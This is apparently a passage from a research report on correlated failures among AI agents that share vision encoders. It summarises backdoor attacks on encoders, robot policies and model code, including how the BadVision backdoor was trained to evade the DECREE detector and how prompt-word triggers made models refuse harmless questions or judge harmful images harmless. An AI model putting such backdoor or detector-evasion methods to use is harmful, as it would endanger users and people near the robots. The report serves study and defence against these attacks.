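An attacker who tampers with an encoder can give it a backdoor, so that it works normally until an image contains a trigger and then produces features the attacker chose in advance. If several VLMs use that encoder unchanged, adding the same trigger to almost any image can make all of them describe it as if it were a picture the attacker chose. The attacks described so far need no tampering, because they exploit weaknesses that arise in ordinary training. A backdoor gives the attacker more control, but only over models whose developers adopt the altered encoder. All the backdoors described here come from research experiments.

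### How downstream models inherit a backdoor

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) introduced a backdoor that several image classifiers can inherit from one pretrained encoder. The trigger was a white square in the corner of the image. The altered encoder gave any image with this square nearly the same features as a reference picture, such as a photograph of a truck. Jia and colleagues then trained classifiers on the altered encoder in the normal way. In six combinations of encoder and task, the classifiers put 95% to 99.7% of images with the square in the class the attacker chose. Their accuracy on ordinary images mostly stayed within one percentage point of normal.

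The label still depends on the classifier, as with the threat images described earlier. When Jia and colleagues used two other photographs of trucks as the reference, the attack's success rate fell to 11.6% and 0.2%, apparently because the classifier did not classify them as trucks.

A VLM is harder to control than a classifier because a caption depends on much more visual detail than a class label does. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, developed a backdoor for VLMs called BadVision. Its trigger is a universal perturbation of at most 8/255. Let g be the honest encoder, g′ the tampered one, t the trigger and x* the attacker's target image. For any image x, the tampered encoder should satisfy

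$$g'(x+t) \approx g(x^*), \qquad g'(x) \approx g(x)$$

The condition on the left links the trigger to the target, and the one on the right preserves normal behaviour. Liu and Zhang also choose a trigger that already moves the untampered encoder's features towards the target, so linking the two takes only a small change to the weights.

Researchers tampered with the CLIP encoder used in LLaVA-1.5 and the EVA encoder used in MiniGPT-4. When the trigger was present, 98–100% of the captions mentioned the main subject of the target image. When the target was the Mona Lisa, LLaVA described photographs of a boat, an aeroplane and a martial-arts class as a painting of a smiling woman. In another selected example, LLaVA received a picture of vehicles stopped at a red light, but it described a tree-lined road and told the driver to keep going.

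A universal perturbation of the same size was much less effective on an encoder that had not been tampered with. It produced the attacker's subject in 10–53% of captions with CLIP, depending on the dataset, and in at most 3% with EVA.

Without the trigger, the tampered CLIP encoder behaved almost normally. LLaVA's caption score on COCO fell from 91.2 to 86.6, and its accuracy on VQAv2 questions fell from 78.5% to 78.4%. BadEncoder, which uses a white square as its trigger, succeeded on CLIP in no more than 4% of cases, and its tampering cut LLaVA's caption score without the trigger to 3.5.

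The BadVision encoder also worked in the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B without further tampering. The attack succeeded on every test image with both the 7B and the 13B version. If both received the same images, their joint failure rate was therefore 100%, which is a common-mode failure in the strict sense, caused by the shared encoder.

The trigger may not work outside the laboratory. Images are processed as they spread online, and Liu and Zhang acknowledge that this may destroy the trigger. The trigger is also a change to an image file, so in this form a robot's camera would not pick it up from a physical scene.

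### What detectors missed

A detector can examine either the encoder or the images it receives. DECREE examines the encoder, searching for a small pattern that makes the features of many different images alike. The smaller the pattern, the lower the score and the more likely the encoder has a backdoor. A score below 0.1 counts as a detection. DECREE detected both encoders with BadEncoder's backdoor. It missed BadVision, which scored 0.220 on CLIP, close to the clean CLIP encoder's 0.223, and 0.498 on EVA.

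BadVision evades DECREE because Liu and Zhang also train the tampered encoder to respond to other perturbations as the clean encoder would. Without this extra training, the tampered CLIP encoder scored 0.051, low enough for DECREE to detect it. But with a trigger that Liu and Zhang had not optimised, the same training lowered the score from 0.181 to 0.072, which made the backdoor easier to find.

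*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the images instead. It hides more and more of an image and tracks how the image's features change. The features of an ordinary image change gradually, but those of an image with a trigger barely change at first, then jump once too little of the trigger is visible for it to work.

The table shows how three image detectors performed on BadVision, in per cent.

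| Detector | Triggered images flagged | Ordinary images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeDe | 7.0 | 29.7 |
| PatchProcessing | 41.0 | 27.5 |
| BackdoorIDS | 97.0 | 23.8 |

DeDe did worse than chance here, flagging ordinary images four times as often as triggered ones. BackdoorIDS caught nearly all the triggered images, but if one image in a thousand carried a trigger, only about one in 250 of its alarms would be real. It also takes about three seconds to check each image, which is too slow for a robot that needs a new decision every half-second.

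### Does the backdoor survive fine-tuning?

The BadVision attack still succeeded in 94% of cases after Liu and Zhang lightly fine-tuned the tampered CLIP encoder with three passes over 30,000 clean images. Robot developers usually change their encoders far more than this.

The closest evidence for robots comes from *Inject Once Survive Later*, in which Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in complete robot policies and then fine-tuned the policies on clean data, as a user would. The trigger was an ordinary object, such as a blue mug, so it could work through a real camera. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed successfully after fine-tuning.

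| Policy and test | Honest policy, trigger in view | Tampered policy, no trigger | Tampered policy, trigger in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 95.4 | 95.0 | 3.1 |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.3 | 90.7 | 8.2 |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 42.6 | 40.8 | 0.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 29.0 | 28.3 | 5.3 |

The untampered policies worked about as well with the trigger object in view as without it, so the object alone did not cause the failures. The figures show that the trigger makes the robot fail, but not that it makes the robot carry out a particular movement. The real robot also failed most of its tasks without any attack.

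These backdoors survived fine-tuning because Zhou and colleagues planted them only in the parts of the policy that fine-tuning changes little. In their measurements, the vision encoder, the projector and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than parts such as the action head, which produces the movements. With the trigger in view, the robot still completed 53% of its tasks when they spread the backdoor over all of OpenVLA's parameters instead, and 83% when they planted it in the parts that change most. Some of that difference may arise before fine-tuning, because the action head may be a poor place to store a link between an object and a failure.

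Ordinary perturbations can survive fine-tuning even though someone attacking an untampered encoder can't choose its weaknesses, as someone planting a backdoor can. But Zhou and colleagues tampered with the encoder, projector and language model together, so their results don't show whether a backdoor in the encoder alone would survive. They also planted their backdoor in a policy that already controlled robots, whereas one in the public SigLIP encoder would have to survive PaliGemma's training and then π0's. Neither experiment involved nearly that much retraining.

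### Tampering with other components

Attackers can also hide a backdoor in the code that comes with a model. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (July 2026), Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues altered the code of the language models inside LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. They did the same to the text encoders of several image generators and of BLIP, which they used for image search. They did not alter the vision encoders.

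The trigger is a word in the user's prompt. The added code changes the model's internal state φ at one layer to

$$\tilde{\varphi} = \varphi + T\,s$$

where T is 1 if the trigger word is present and 0 otherwise. The vector s pushes the model towards behaviour the attacker chose, such as refusing to answer. Without the trigger word the code adds nothing, so ordinary tests show no loss of accuracy. With it, Qwen3-VL refused every harmless question and LLaVA refused about 99%. In another test, both models judged every harmful image to be harmless.

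Fine-tuning does not remove the code that detects the trigger, because that code has no trainable weights. Fine-tuning might still weaken the attack by changing how later layers respond to s.

People are poor at spotting such code. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners unaltered and altered versions of two model files. Nobody noticed a backdoor unprompted, and most preferred the altered version of each file. After a warning, one person found the backdoor in one of the two models. The practitioners had only a few minutes, but they were given the right files, which a real user would have to find first.

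An automatic check of the models' internal states did much better. It caught all the triggered prompts for Qwen3-VL and 92.4% for BLIP, with false-alarm rates of 2.6% and 9.9%. An attacker who knew about the check could try to evade it by spreading the change over several layers.

A text encoder can also carry a backdoor in its weights. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) gives the example of a trigger that makes the encoder always output the features for "cat", which affects several applications built on it.

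*Robot Collapse* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on robots that works without tampering with any of the original components. In these robots, a language model plans the task, a vision model locates the objects and a control program moves the arm. The attacker inserts an extra model between the planner and the vision model. When a trigger object such as a yellow CD is in view, the extra model changes the names of the objects to look for. The vision model still works correctly, but it locates the wrong object because it was given the wrong name.

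The three main versions of this attack had average success rates of 86–90% in simulation and 35–56% on a real arm. The real-world results depended heavily on how capable the robot was. With Qwen-VL-Max as the vision model, the robot normally completed 89% of its tasks, and the version that redirects it to an object of the attacker's choice succeeded 83% of the time. That version never succeeded with MiniGPT-v2, with which the robot normally completed only 31% of its tasks. Robots with different encoders could all be vulnerable to this attack if the same company assembled their software.

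### How the attacker's position differs

An attacker can exploit an untampered encoder just by downloading it and placing an altered image where agents will process it. A backdoor attack also requires developers to adopt the tampered encoder. Jia and colleagues note that their attack works only if the user gets the encoder from an untrusted source, which could be the original provider or someone who republishes a modified copy. A tampered copy of CLIP would affect only the models built from that copy, so an attacker would have to compromise OpenAI's own release to reach most CLIP users. A backdoor therefore exposes fewer agents than a weakness in the untampered encoder does, though it gives the attacker more reliable control over them.

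Compromising a trusted source is difficult but plausible. Briglia and colleagues point to a 2026 supply-chain incident involving LiteLLM, a software library that connects applications to language models. Model repositories also commonly ask users to run the provider's code, so such a request is weak evidence of tampering.

Anyone can look for weaknesses in a public encoder that hasn't been tampered with and publish them. A backdoor is harder to find by testing, because only the attacker knows the trigger. However, tampering changes the weights or the code, so a developer who has the official version can check their copy against it. This doesn't help if the official version was tampered with, and it helps less with a fine-tuned encoder, whose weights should differ from the original.

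Once discovered, a backdoor may be easier to fix than a weakness in a clean encoder. The tampered CLIP encoder's features for ordinary images had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 to the clean encoder's. A developer who kept the encoder frozen could therefore probably swap in the clean one without retraining the rest of the model, although Liu and Zhang do not report trying this. A developer who fine-tuned the encoder would have to repeat the fine-tuning from a clean copy.

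If an encoder is vulnerable but has not been tampered with, there is no clean version to restore. Developers can switch to an adversarially trained encoder such as FARE, but in tests by Mei and colleagues, this made LLaVA somewhat worse at captioning ordinary images. Whether or not the encoder was tampered with, replacing the public file would not repair models already in use, because each contains its own copy. Every downstream developer would have to release an update, and every operator would have to install it.

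## How far does the comparison with software monoculture hold?

The comparison with software monoculture fits agents that contain identical copies of an encoder, but fits less well once developers have retrained the encoder. It is most misleading about defence, because a standard way to protect uniform software does not work against altered images. Experiments with software also show that separately written programs can still fail together.

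### The case for and against uniform software

In *CyberInsecurity*, seven computer-security specialists argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was itself a security risk (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). If most computers run the same software, they share its flaws, and an attacker who finds one can use it against all of them.

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later found weaknesses in this argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010), he points out that an organisation needs more money and expertise to run two operating systems than one. A single system locked down by experts is safer than two set up by less skilled staff. Two systems also add very little diversity compared with the millions of different genomes in a natural population.

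Ken Birman and Fred Schneider considered how attackers would react to uniform software in their report on a 2007 workshop about the US Air Force's plan to put almost the same software on all its new desktop computers. The report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, distinguishes three kinds of attack. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in a machine's set-up, and uniformity reduces these because experts can check one standard set-up carefully. Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself, and uniformity makes these worse. Trust attacks use one compromised machine to reach others that trust it, and diversity can help these attackers because they can choose whichever machine is easiest to break into.

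The workshop report recommended going ahead with uniform desktops but adding automated diversity, such as address-space randomisation, which puts parts of a program in different memory locations on different machines. An exploit written for one memory layout will then usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) also defends this combination and calls the usual view of monocultures oversimplified.

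For AI agents, the effect of uniformity depends on how many of them the attacker needs to fool. Suppose an altered image has a 30% chance of fooling each of two agents. If their failures are independent, it fools at least one of them 51% of the time and both 9% of the time. If they always fail together, both figures are 30%. Identical agents are therefore riskier when the attacker must fool both, as when one is a backup for the other, but safer when fooling either one is enough, as when both can open the same customer database.

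### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was still widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

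CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature released in February 2024, which defined 21 input fields although the program supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm at first because every rule that used the feature, including those in the tests, accepted anything in the 21st field. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific value there. When the program tried to read the missing value, it went past the end of its list and crashed the computer.

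CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* explains.

Nobody attacked these computers, but the outage was a common-mode failure in the strict sense. It also shows that market share is a poor guide to how much harm a shared component can do. The same is probably true of encoders. An encoder used in a few models that run hospital or factory equipment could do more harm than one used in dozens of research models.

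### How shared encoders differ from shared software

The affected computers all received the same faulty file. LLaVA models with the same frozen CLIP encoder come close to this, as do all the robots that run one version of one policy. But those robots share the whole policy, so a joint failure would not show that the encoder caused it. OpenVLA and π0 are more like two programs that began with some of the same code, which their developers have since rewritten. Both may still have flaws from the original code, but finding out requires testing.

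The CrowdStrike fault was also more predictable. Once a computer had loaded the file, it crashed the next time Windows triggered the faulty rule. An altered image usually only makes failure more likely. OpenVLA still completed a third of its tasks when the patch made on its ancestor VLM was in view. But an attacker may not need a reliable attack. A patch on a factory wall could stay in view while a robot attempted thousands of tasks, and one failure might be enough to injure someone.

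An adversarial image is a technology attack by the workshop's definitions, and uniformity makes such attacks worse. But the recommended protection, automated diversity, doesn't carry over to adversarial images. Address-space randomisation changes where a program's parts are in memory, which works because many exploits depend on those locations. It doesn't change what the program computes, and an adversarial image exploits what the network computes. Two networks can have different weights and still fail on exactly the same altered images, like the pair in Gupta and colleagues' rotation example.

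Schneider describes a similar limit for software, where automated diversity can't stop attacks that exploit an interface's intended behavior. Diversity protects against altered images only if it changes the network's outputs for those images. Fine-tuning can change them, but developers don't fine-tune for that purpose, and strong attacks on image classifiers still worked after fine-tuning.

A vulnerable encoder is also harder to repair than CrowdStrike's software was. CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the program reading past the end of its list. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running its software were online again. An encoder's weakness comes from millions of weights rather than one wrong number, and changing them may require retraining the models built on it.

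CrowdStrike could also update its customers' computers directly, so a bad file spread within minutes, but the company could withdraw it quickly. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines. The publisher of an open encoder cannot update the copies in other companies' products. This makes repair slow, but a bad new version of SigLIP would not disable existing robots overnight.

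Another difference is that a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine, while an altered image normally has to be put where each agent will process it. *Agent Smith* showed an exception in simulation, but its agents were designed to pass pictures to one another. The CrowdStrike file did not copy itself either, since the company's own update system delivered it. A large advertising network could similarly deliver an altered advertisement to many browsing agents.

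### Programs written separately still fail together

Using different encoders gives less protection if separately developed systems tend to make the same mistakes. Software engineers have studied this problem in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the answer that most of them give.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a carefully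 checked reference program.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using the same specification, 23 AI models and three programming languages.

| | People, 1986 | AI coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the first 200 tests | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
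| Tests on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 127 | About 115 |

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) gives the expected figure for 1986. Joint failures were about ten times as common in 1986 as they would be if programs failed independently, and 3.7 times as common in 2026. The 2026 ratio is lower partly because one very unreliable program, which failed 10,469 times, raises the expected number of joint failures. The 17 programs written in Rust had 419 joint failures, compared with about 5 expected if they failed independently.

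The effect is clearer in individual pairs of programs. In 1986, one program from the University of California failed on 97 of the million tests, and one from the University of Virginia failed on 2,297. Both failed on 94 of the same tests, whereas about 0.2 shared failures would be expected if the failures were independent (97 × 2,297 ÷ 1,000,000).

The programmers had made similar mistakes in geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, for instance, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

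Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. The 2026 results make the original finding more convincing, although they come from the same specification and may not apply to other kinds of program.

Both experiments are consistent with diversity having some benefit. When Ron and colleagues combined the AI-written programs in groups of three and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests. But 32% of the groups still failed at least once. Those groups failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419, which suggests that nearly all the remaining failures came from one widely shared mistake. Many of the programs had computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest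 circle that contains them, and majority voting can't correct a mistake that most of the programs in a group make.

### From shared specifications to shared training data

Encoder developers don't work from a common specification, but they often train on similar images. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show mathematically how this can produce joint failures. Suppose a certain kind of object appears in a share p of all images. The chance that a training set of n images contains none of them is

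$$(1-p)^n$$

Suppose an object appears in 1 in 10,000 images. A training set of 10,000 randomly drawn images then has about a 37% chance of not including it. If a model fails on the object whenever its training set does not include it, three models trained on the same set have a 37% chance of all failing on it. That chance falls to about 5% (0.37³) if each model has its own independently drawn set of the same size.

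Public encoders learn from hundreds of millions of images, so few common objects will be missing from their training data. But ordinary web photographs include almost no adversarial images, so separate collections of them leave the same gap. One altered image won't necessarily fool every encoder as a result, but collecting more ordinary photographs may not help.

Cohen and colleagues also say that separate training does help when a model's failures depend on random choices during training. Developers can then train several models on the same data and expect them to fail together less often. The evidence is less encouraging for attacks on images, which transferred well between Gupta and colleagues' ten classifiers, even though the classifiers had different random starting weights. The classifiers differed in no other way.

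Knight and Leveson chose their tests at random, and at least two programs failed together on only about one test in 800. An attacker would instead search for an input that causes joint failure and use it repeatedly. A low rate of joint failure on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence that two encoders will resist the same attack.

### Harm without an attack

A shared model can also do harm without an attack or any unusual event. A job applicant whom one employer's software wrongly rejects can try another employer, but this won't help if both use the same software. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues measured how often different systems reject the same people, an effect they called outcome homogenisation. Cohen and colleagues write that this work supports the idea that shared pretrained models and training data worsen this effect.

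Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that sharing an algorithm can also hurt the employers who use it. In their model, two firms rank the same candidates. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list who is still available. A firm can make its own ranking or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives the same ranking to both firms if both use it. Under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it.

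A small example shows how this can happen. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the firms' own rankings and by 0.46 for the algorithm. The algorithm puts the best candidate first about 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a firm's own ranking. The table gives the average value of the candidate a firm hires.

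| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Both firms therefore choose the algorithm and get 6.18 each, although they would have got 6.21 each with their own rankings. They do worse because the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list. If it had used its own ranking, its judgement might have corrected a mistake by the other firm.

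This theorem doesn't apply directly to most agents that share a vision encoder. Two robots in different warehouses don't compete for the same parcel, so one robot's choice doesn't leave the other with a worse parcel. The incentives may still be similar. Each developer gains from choosing the most accurate encoder, while much of the harm from a joint failure may fall on people who had no part in that choice.

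## How would one measure whether many agents fail at the same moment?

The most direct method is to give all the agents the same inputs and record which agents fail on each one. Attack studies usually publish only each agent's failure rate. Those rates put limits on how often the agents fail together, and in one case the limits are tight enough to prove that a single patch caused joint failures in several robot policies. But the rates can't show whether the failures coincide more often than they would by chance.

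### The same average with a much worse bad day

Suppose N agents process the same image, each fails with probability p, and any two agents' failures have a correlation of ρ. The correlation is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the two agents always fail together. The average number of failures is Np, whatever the value of ρ. The variance is

$$\text{Var} = Np(1-p)\,\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big]$$

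The part before the brackets is the variance for N agents whose failures are uncorrelated. The term with ρ appears because each agent's failures can be correlated with those of the other N − 1 agents.

If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on an image (p = 0.01), an average of 10 fail per image. The standard deviation of that count is about 3 if the correlation between agents' failures (ρ) is 0, about 10 if ρ is 0.01, and about 70 if ρ is 0.5. A test of only two agents would need nearly 40,000 trials to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero.

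Very different patterns of failure can produce a standard deviation of 70. All 1,000 agents might fail on one image in 200, with about five failing on each of the others. Alternatively, half of the agents might fail on 2% of images and none might fail on the rest. Both patterns have an average of about 10 failures and a correlation of about 0.5, so one can't work out the worst case from these two numbers.

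The first pattern is also easy to miss. An operator who checked 100 images would have a 61% chance of seeing no mass failure. In that case, the operator would estimate the failure rate at about 0.5%, half its true value.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers in nuclear safety have long dealt with backup systems that fail together. Their beta-factor model assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable every copy at once, while the rest are independent. The chance that all N copies fail is then roughly

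$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta p + \big[(1-\beta)\,p\big]^N$$

Suppose p is 0.01 and β is 0.1. Two copies both fail about 11 times in 10,000, compared with once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. A third copy lowers the rate at which all copies fail together only to about 10 in 10,000, because extra copies don't remove the shared causes. When p is small, β is roughly equal to the correlation ρ. For β = 0.5, the model predicts the first pattern above, in which the whole fleet occasionally fails.

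The model fits a faulty software update, which disables every copy, better than an altered image, which may fool only some copies, as in the second pattern. β also reflects how often shared causes arise on their own, but an attacker can put an image in view on purpose. For attacks, the more useful number is the share of agents that fail together once the image is present.

### What separate failure rates can prove

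One version of the object-associated patch from Liu and colleagues, not shown in the earlier table, made OpenVLA-OFT fail in 50.75% of trials and π0 in 75.75%. The two must therefore have failed together in at least 26.5% of trials (50.75 + 75.75 − 100) and at most 50.75%. If their failures were independent, they would fail together in 38.4% of trials.

The rates for each LIBERO suite narrow this range. The table gives percentages of trials, and the last three columns are calculated from the two failure rates.

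| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT fails | π0 fails | Both fail, minimum | Both fail, if independent within the suite | Both fail, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 88 | 97 | 85 | 85.4 | 88 |
| Spatial | 21 | 63 | 0 | 13.2 | 21 |
| Object | 65 | 79 | 44 | 51.4 | 65 |
| Goal | 29 | 64 | 0 | 18.6 | 29 |
| Average | 50.75 | 75.75 | 32.25 | 42.1 | 50.75 |

The expected joint rate rises from 38.4% to 42.1% because the patch harmed both policies most on the same two suites, Long and Object. A researcher who measured a joint rate of 42% and compared it with 38.4% would wrongly conclude that the policies tend to fail on the same trials within a suite. Differences between individual tasks could cause the same mistake.

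These rates show that the patch made joint failures more common. The two policies failed together in at least 32.25% of trials under attack, compared with at most 11.75% with a patch of random noise.

The result for Long is even stronger. The four policies that Liu and colleagues did not use to make the patch failed in 78%, 88%, 90% and 97% of its 100 trials, so all four must have failed together in at least 53. They could have failed together in at most 18 trials with random noise and at most 2 without a patch. This is a common-mode failure across policies from different teams, although the four have no encoder in common.

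The averages from Pang and colleagues, who attacked two policies descended from the same VLM, are weaker evidence of simultaneous failure. Their patch made OpenVLA fail in 66.8% of attempts and UniVLA in 54.05%, so the joint failure rate must have been at least 20.85%. Under random noise, that rate could have been as high as 32.45%, so the patch may not have increased it at all. They also placed the patch at a random position each time, so the two policies may not have received the same image even when they attempted the same task from the same starting scene.

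### The records that would settle it

Researchers would need to publish the result of every trial, along with the task, the starting scene, the patch and its position. For two policies, this comes down to four counts: trials in which both failed, only the first failed, only the second failed, or neither did. If a and b are the two failure rates and j is the joint rate, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{j-ab}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}}$$

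For OpenVLA-OFT and π0, the published rates are consistent with any correlation from −0.29 to 0.57. Liu and colleagues ran every policy from the same ten starting scenes for each task, so the actual correlation could probably be calculated from their logs. With 400 trials, a joint rate near 42% would have a margin of error of about 5 points, which is enough to distinguish it from 50% but not from 45%.

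Repeating each trial would help, because π0 builds its movements from random noise and may succeed on one attempt and fail on another from the same scene. Researchers should also record when each robot first goes wrong, because two robots can fail the same task a minute apart, and that gap matters if one person has to rescue both.

An operator already running agents can estimate ρ from the variance formula. If 1,000 agents average 10 failures an hour with a standard deviation of 10, ρ is about 0.009. A power cut or an unusually busy hour would also raise the variance, so the operator would still need to find out what the failed agents had in common.

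### When sharing does and doesn't make failures more alike

Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring concerned the cost of a shared algorithm to employers. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked instead at the people whom every system fails. Their measure of outcome homogenisation divides the observed rate of such failures by the rate expected if the systems failed independently:

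$$H = \frac{P(\text{all systems fail the same person})}{\text{product of the systems' failure rates}}$$

A value of 1 means that joint failures are as common as chance predicts, and 2 means that they are twice as common.

H can be misleading when failures are frequent. For two systems, it can't exceed 1 divided by the higher failure rate. For OpenVLA-OFT and π0 under the patch, H could be at most 1.32, even if π0 failed every trial that OpenVLA-OFT failed. For the two student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, which rarely failed, H was above 400. A low H under a strong attack therefore doesn't mean that the systems rarely fail together.

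An experiment by Bommasani and colleagues shows that sharing training data can increase joint failures without changing the average error rate. They trained pairs of simple models on records of German loans, one to predict whether a loan was a good risk and the other whether it was large. In some pairs, both models learned from the same records, while in others each model had its own records from the same dataset. Error rates were nearly identical for the two kinds of pairs, but models that shared records more often failed on the same people. The pattern generally held for other datasets and types of model, with some exceptions.

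Sharing a pretrained model had a less predictable effect. Bommasani and colleagues used photographs of celebrities to train one model to detect earrings and another to detect necklaces. They built such pairs in three ways: by training linear classifiers on frozen CLIP features, by fine-tuning CLIP, and by training networks of the same design from scratch. The pairs trained from scratch had the most similar failures, followed by the frozen CLIP pairs and then the fine-tuned pairs. The researchers had expected the pairs trained from scratch to have the least similar failures.

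Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the networks trained from scratch picked up the same quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training protected the networks built on it. The experiment doesn't show that sharing an encoder is harmless, because it didn't pair CLIP with another pretrained encoder. Choi and colleagues found that models with the same encoder made much more similar errors than models with different encoders.

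Counting shared weights may be a poor way to measure how much models share. In a similar test with the language model RoBERTa, one light fine-tuning method left 99.92% of the original weights unchanged, yet failures were about as similar as after full fine-tuning. Each task used different texts, so Bommasani and colleagues could compare only error rates for texts about men and women, which made this test rougher.

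### Shared errors in language models

Researchers have measured shared errors in far more language models than vision encoders. These studies, like those of Bommasani and of Choi, measure naturally occurring errors rather than errors caused by attacks.

Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

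The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Some of that agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Still, such data can point to sharing that developers haven't disclosed. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

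In one simulation, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers' choices were independent, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, asked how much information several copies of one model provide. Ten copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70. It was below 1 because the copies choose their words partly at random. The effective number of independent forecasters uses the same factor as the variance formula:

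$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

For ten copies this gives about 1.4, and adding more copies cannot raise the result above 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. By the same formula, the 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.5 in the first example count as only about two.

Some of the correlation remains even when the models differ. Begin and colleagues compared four model families and found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models, so using the same model added about 0.28. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may make errors more alike than usual.

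Later training can also raise error correlation. In Tulu 3, an open model, the error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after a training stage that teaches a model which answers people prefer. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 64.4% to 66.7%, so an operator tracking accuracy alone would have missed the change in correlation.

Testing every pair of models on every task would be expensive, so it would help to predict which pairs will fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to do this for 38 models using only their written answers to open-ended prompts. If C(x) is the size of text x after compression, the distance between two texts is

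$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

Suppose two answers each compress to 1,000 bytes. If they compress to 1,300 bytes when joined, they share a lot of structure and the distance is 0.3. If the joined text compresses to 2,000 bytes, the distance is 1. Tieman and Markou also shuffled the characters of each answer and repeated the calculation, which let them remove the part of the distance that comes only from how often each character appears.

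Tieman and Markou then compared the distances between models' writing with how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten other sets of questions. Some wrong answers are common across models, so they used the other models' responses to estimate how much agreement to expect on each question. After they adjusted for accuracy and similarity of meaning, pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer errors on all ten sets. But the average rank correlation was only −0.22, so the method could suggest which pairs to test first but could not replace the tests. They did not test images or attacks.

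## What would reduce the shared risk?

The publisher of an encoder can protect many agents at once by training it to resist altered images, but only agents that keep the encoder unchanged are sure to benefit. Developers who retrain the encoder have to protect it themselves. Robot operators can also check the camera's readings against the robot's joint sensors. Using several encoders gives only limited protection, because an attacker can optimise one image against all of them.

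### Publishing a more robust encoder

In adversarial training, each step first finds a small change to an image that makes the network err, then adjusts the weights so that the change does less harm. TeCoA applied this to CLIP as an image classifier. FARE, which Mei and colleagues describe as a defence for VLMs, needs no labels. If g₀ is the original encoder, FARE trains a new encoder g to make this quantity small:

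$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\big\|^2$$

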